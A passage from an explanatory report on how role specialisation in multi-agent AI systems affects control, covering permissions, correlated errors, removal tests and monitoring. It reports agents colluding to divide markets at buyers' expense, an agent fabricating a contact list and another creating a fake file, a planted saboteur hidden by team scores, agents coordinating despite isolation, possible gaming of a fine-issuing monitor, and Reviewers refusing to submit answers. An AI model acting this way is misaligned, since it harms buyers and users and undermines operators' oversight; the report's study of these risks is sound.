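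No general rule exists for correcting such forecasts. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed the same or grew slightly as groups went from 20 to 500 members, whereas Baumann and Starnini cite experiments in which it weakened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing all the agents together over many rounds, in the configuration they will run in. This would detect roles that take time to form, but a new run of the same system could still assign those roles to different agents.

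### Retraining and changes of members

Retraining a team from new random weights in effect picks one of the 140 arrangements at random again. Even if the team again needs three eaters, three cleaners and a helper, a given agent gets its old role back 39% of the time, and the whole arrangement recurs less than 1% of the time. Further training from the existing weights should preserve more of the old arrangement, because the agents start out different and learned differences can persist, as they did for the two agents joined by a bar.

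When a group member is replaced, the newcomer has to fit the vacancy, and the others may respond to its arrival, as one agent did in the simulated supply chain. A group's overall behaviour may be more robust than its individual roles. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that the average behaviour of language-model groups returned towards its earlier level after the researchers replaced disruptive members with fresh ones. But an average can recover even if different agents now do the work, so a test of whether roles survive has to follow each agent separately.

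## How does specialisation affect control of the system?

Specialisation makes it easier to state what each agent is for and to limit what it can do, but it makes agents harder to replace and can hide what the group is doing as a whole. Control also depends heavily on whether a designer assigned the roles, because an operator can write rules for a role only if she knows that it exists and which agent holds it. When roles emerge in training, she may know neither.

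### How separate roles can help

Suppose an insurer uses one agent to read claims and another to pay them. The reading agent needs access to customers' documents but not to the bank account, so its mistakes cannot move money directly. The insurer can also use claims with known correct outcomes to test the paying agent separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends narrowing permissions whenever one agent delegates work to another. It also recommends handing over work in a form with fixed fields, such as the claim number and the amount, so that a program can detect missing entries.

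These limits achieve little if the reading agent can get the paying agent to make a payment just by asking. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent uses its permissions on behalf of one that lacks them. The remedy is to check that the responsible person has authorised each sensitive action, however trustworthy the request looks.

Assigning an agent a role in its prompt gives weaker control than limiting what the system allows it to do, because a model can ignore the prompt. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) told a planning agent not to give a final answer. In a stricter version, the agent's output format had no field for an answer, so it could not submit one even if the model wrote one.

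Agents that differ may also be less likely to fail together. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, they both miss 1% of faults when their mistakes are independent and 10% when their mistakes are always the same. Two copies of one model may be close to that worst case even if one is called "planner" and the other "reviewer". Different models also share many errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

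A mixed group can also spread one member's mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people during the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies shared a digital workspace. Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

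### When one specialist fails

If agents fail independently and each works 90% of the time, two specialists that depend on each other can function only 81% of the time. With two generalists, one or the other is working 99% of the time.

In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that brought objects down a slope to a nest. Generalists carried each object all the way. In specialist pairs, a "dropper" let objects slide down the slope to a storage area, and a "collector" took them from there to the nest. The researchers used an algorithm modelled on evolution to train three controllers for each job. Pairs of generalists delivered more objects than pairs of specialists. The best dropper had the lowest score when paired with a collector that circled on one side of the storage area, because its skill could not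 make up for the objects the collector never reached.

The training setup favoured the generalists. Their training trials each lasted four simulated minutes and each specialist's lasted one, so the two specialists together had half as much training time. All the robots also trained alone, which is a greater handicap for the specialists because they rely on a partner. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a weak specialist limits a team than that generalists are better overall.

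A team's score may not show which member is weak. The Cleanup team that Mao and Perrault trained scored well although one of its agents hardly moved. A score can also hide a harmful member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), researchers told one language model to make its team's answers worse in exercises about surviving a disaster. The teams' results barely fell, because members compromised between their opinions. This made the teams robust but also diluted the advice of real experts. An operator watching only the score would probably not have noticed the saboteur. Compromise does not protect a team when the harmful agent is the only one doing a job.

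### Safe agents in an unsafe group

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a group can be unsafe even if each member is safe when tested alone. Agents that faithfully serve different people may conflict. Agents with the same aim may still fail to coordinate, for example by overloading a shared resource.

A group can also have abilities that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has fewer restrictions. On the task of producing code with security flaws, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Testing each model separately can therefore miss what they can do together. The experiment simulated a malicious person dividing the work, so it does not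 show that agents would find such a division themselves.

Small errors can add up in the same way. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly and checked whether it could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of about 6% per rewrite, which might have seemed acceptable in a test of a single step.

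*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigates a real case in which OpenAI agents coordinated. The agents' designers had meant to isolate them from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

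### Sellers that divided a market

Specialisation can benefit the agents at other people's expense. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two copies of one language model run competing firms that could each make products A and B. In each of 50 rounds, the copies chose how much of each product to make. They could not communicate, but they saw results from up to 15 earlier rounds and kept private notes. The price of each product in dollars was

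100 − *Q*/2

where *Q* is the number of units both firms made. In the main experiments, one firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

The table gives calculated results for one round. The left column shows the firms at the Nash equilibrium, and the right column shows the results when each makes only its cheaper product, in the most profitable quantity. Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

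| | Firms compete in both products | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73 | 60 |
| Price | $63 | $70 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 |
| Buyers' surplus | $2,689 | $1,800 |

Dividing the market raises profits by a quarter and cuts buyers' surplus by a third. Either firm could gain $200 in one round by also making 20 units of its rival's product. But if the rival responded by competing in both products from then on, each firm would earn $356 less per round than with the market divided.

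In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and buyers' surplus was 73% of its competitive level. An updated version of the paper covers six models, all of which now have much stronger successors. Many of the six divided the market, but only a few also restricted production enough to harm buyers. In one round with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a firm that had abandoned product A made 85 units of B. That output implies a price for B of $57.50 or less, which is below the competitive price.

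The firms were not fully interchangeable in the main experiments, because each firm's costs favoured a particular product. However, a cost difference of $1 was enough for them to divide the market in one run, and GPT-4.1 agents did so even when costs were equal. Nobody told the agents to collude, but their instructions mentioned that making little or none of a product could be justified.

Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. But an agent would also stay away if it wrongly believed that the other product was unprofitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to a rival's move, so prices alone cannot establish it. One could test for retaliation by making one agent enter the other's market and watching how the other responds. The result would affect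 the choice of remedy, because better information might help an agent that misunderstands its market but would not stop one that punishes competitors.

Later experiments varied the number and size of the sellers. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran all five firms in a market. The four largest, with 95% of the market between them, made less than they would at the Nash equilibrium, while the smallest made more. Copies of one model therefore behaved differently depending on their position in the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found prices 22% above the competitive level with two language-model sellers and 36% above it with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five.

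### Changing what pays

A designer can discourage a harmful division of labour by making it less profitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the market experiment with newer models, running it 90 times under each of three sets of rules. With no restriction, they classed 50% of runs as ending in severe market division. A written ban in the prompt reduced this only to 44%, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, divided the market more with the ban than without it.

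Fines worked much better. A monitoring program measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's sales were. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Severe division fell to 5.6% of runs. The firms still often broke the rules, and the program issued 427 fines.

The researchers judged success largely by the same measures that triggered the fines, so the firms may partly have learned to satisfy the monitor. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines could explain some of this. Measuring buyers' surplus directly would show more clearly whether the public benefited. Discouraging specialisation also raises production costs when firms are good at different things. At the equilibrium in the table, each firm makes about 27 units that its rival could have made for $10 less apiece.

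Designers can also change the task to reduce specialists' advantage, as adding a second pot did in the simulated kitchens. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* gives a way to estimate how much time two agents save by each doing the whole job in parallel instead of splitting it into complementary parts. The designer has to pay for the extra equipment, and training may still produce specialists.

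### Keeping agents replaceable

Training agents in different positions prepares them to take over one another's jobs. The best evidence is a small experiment with the simulated supply chain, in which only agents that changed places learned to help one another, though they took longer to train.

Varying the number of agents in training can help a team cope with losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) compared two policies for drones that collect data, one trained with a fixed number of drones and the other with teams of different sizes. Both started the test with five drones, some of which then failed. As failures became more likely, the success rate dropped sharply for the fixed-size policy but stayed high for the other. The experiment measured whether the team finished its mission, so it does not show whether any drone had a lasting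 role or which drones took over the work of those that failed.

When all agents have the same weights, each has the skills for every job, so agents are easier to replace. Deka and Sycara's guards and attackers divided their work while sharing weights. But an agent that keeps its assignment in private notes is still hard to replace unless its replacement gets the notes too. A flaw in the shared network also affects the whole team. Sharing weights can also prevent useful roles from forming. This happened when Mao and Perrault had their Cleanup agents share one adapter, though they trained that version only once.

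### Choosing how much agents differ

Diversity Control lets a designer set a team's System Neural Diversity (SND), and Bettini and colleagues found that a well-chosen value improves performance. They tested its effect on reward but not on safety. A cap on SND gives little protection against one unusual agent, because that agent's difference from its teammates affects SND less as the team grows. With a cap of 0.2, one agent in a team of 50 could be at a distance of 5 from 49 identical teammates, and 5 may be more than the maximum possible distance between two policies. A designer worried about a single outlier would do better to limit the largest distance between any two agents.

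Designers can also mix agents built on different models, though they then have more models to test and maintain. The evidence that this prevents collusion is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that sellers could not sustain high prices when some used language models and others used Q-learning, a simpler method of learning by trial and error. Mixing language models from different companies seems to help less. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) put models from four companies in one market and found that variety by itself did not reduce collusion, and that a single seller could determine how high or how stable prices were. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' unrestricted runs, pairs of different models averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.0 for pairs of copies.

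### Assigning roles openly

If a designer assigns the roles, an operator knows from the start which agent should do what. Yang and colleagues tested how assigned roles affect performance in teams of three agents running on the same model. A Planner broke down a mathematics or science problem, an Executor solved it, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. After a wrong submission, an evaluator with access to the solution gave the team a hint.

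When the researchers replaced the three role descriptions with one general prompt, the agents largely stopped specialising, but their first answers were just as accurate. Teams without roles were also better at correcting a wrong first answer in all five combinations of model and test. The main reason seems to be that Reviewers often refused to submit anything, so their teams received fewer hints. In a follow-up on 400 problems with one model, the researchers kept the roles but had the team submit an answer in every cycle. The share of wrong first answers that the team eventually corrected rose from 20% to 61%.

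A wrong submission did no harm in this experiment and earned the team a hint. If submitting an answer means paying a claim or changing software that people rely on, the operator may want a Reviewer that often refuses. In either case, the designer has to choose who can approve an action as carefully as who does the work.

Extra roles can also add model calls without improving results. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with a planner and a critic made 14 more model calls per task than a single agent and succeeded no more often. The model had only about seven billion weights, so a stronger one might make better use of the roles.

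### Removing and swapping agents

Removing an agent in a test shows whether the others can manage without it, which an operator needs to know before shutting down a faulty one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends making agents unavailable, corrupting the work they pass on and delaying their replies, then checking whether the rest of the system contains the fault or makes it worse. The drone experiment shows that such tests can reveal differences that are invisible while every agent works. Teams of language models need these tests too, because the agents in El Kandoussi's groups usually only remarked on a crashed agent and left its work undone.

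The number of possible tests grows quickly with the size of the team. A team of seven allows 7 tests that remove one agent, 21 that remove two and 42 that replace one agent with a copy of another. Each test needs to be repeated several times because the same team can behave differently between runs. Realistic tests of large systems can be too expensive to run in full. A tester who can't run every test could begin with any agent that is the only one to hold a permission or do a particular job.
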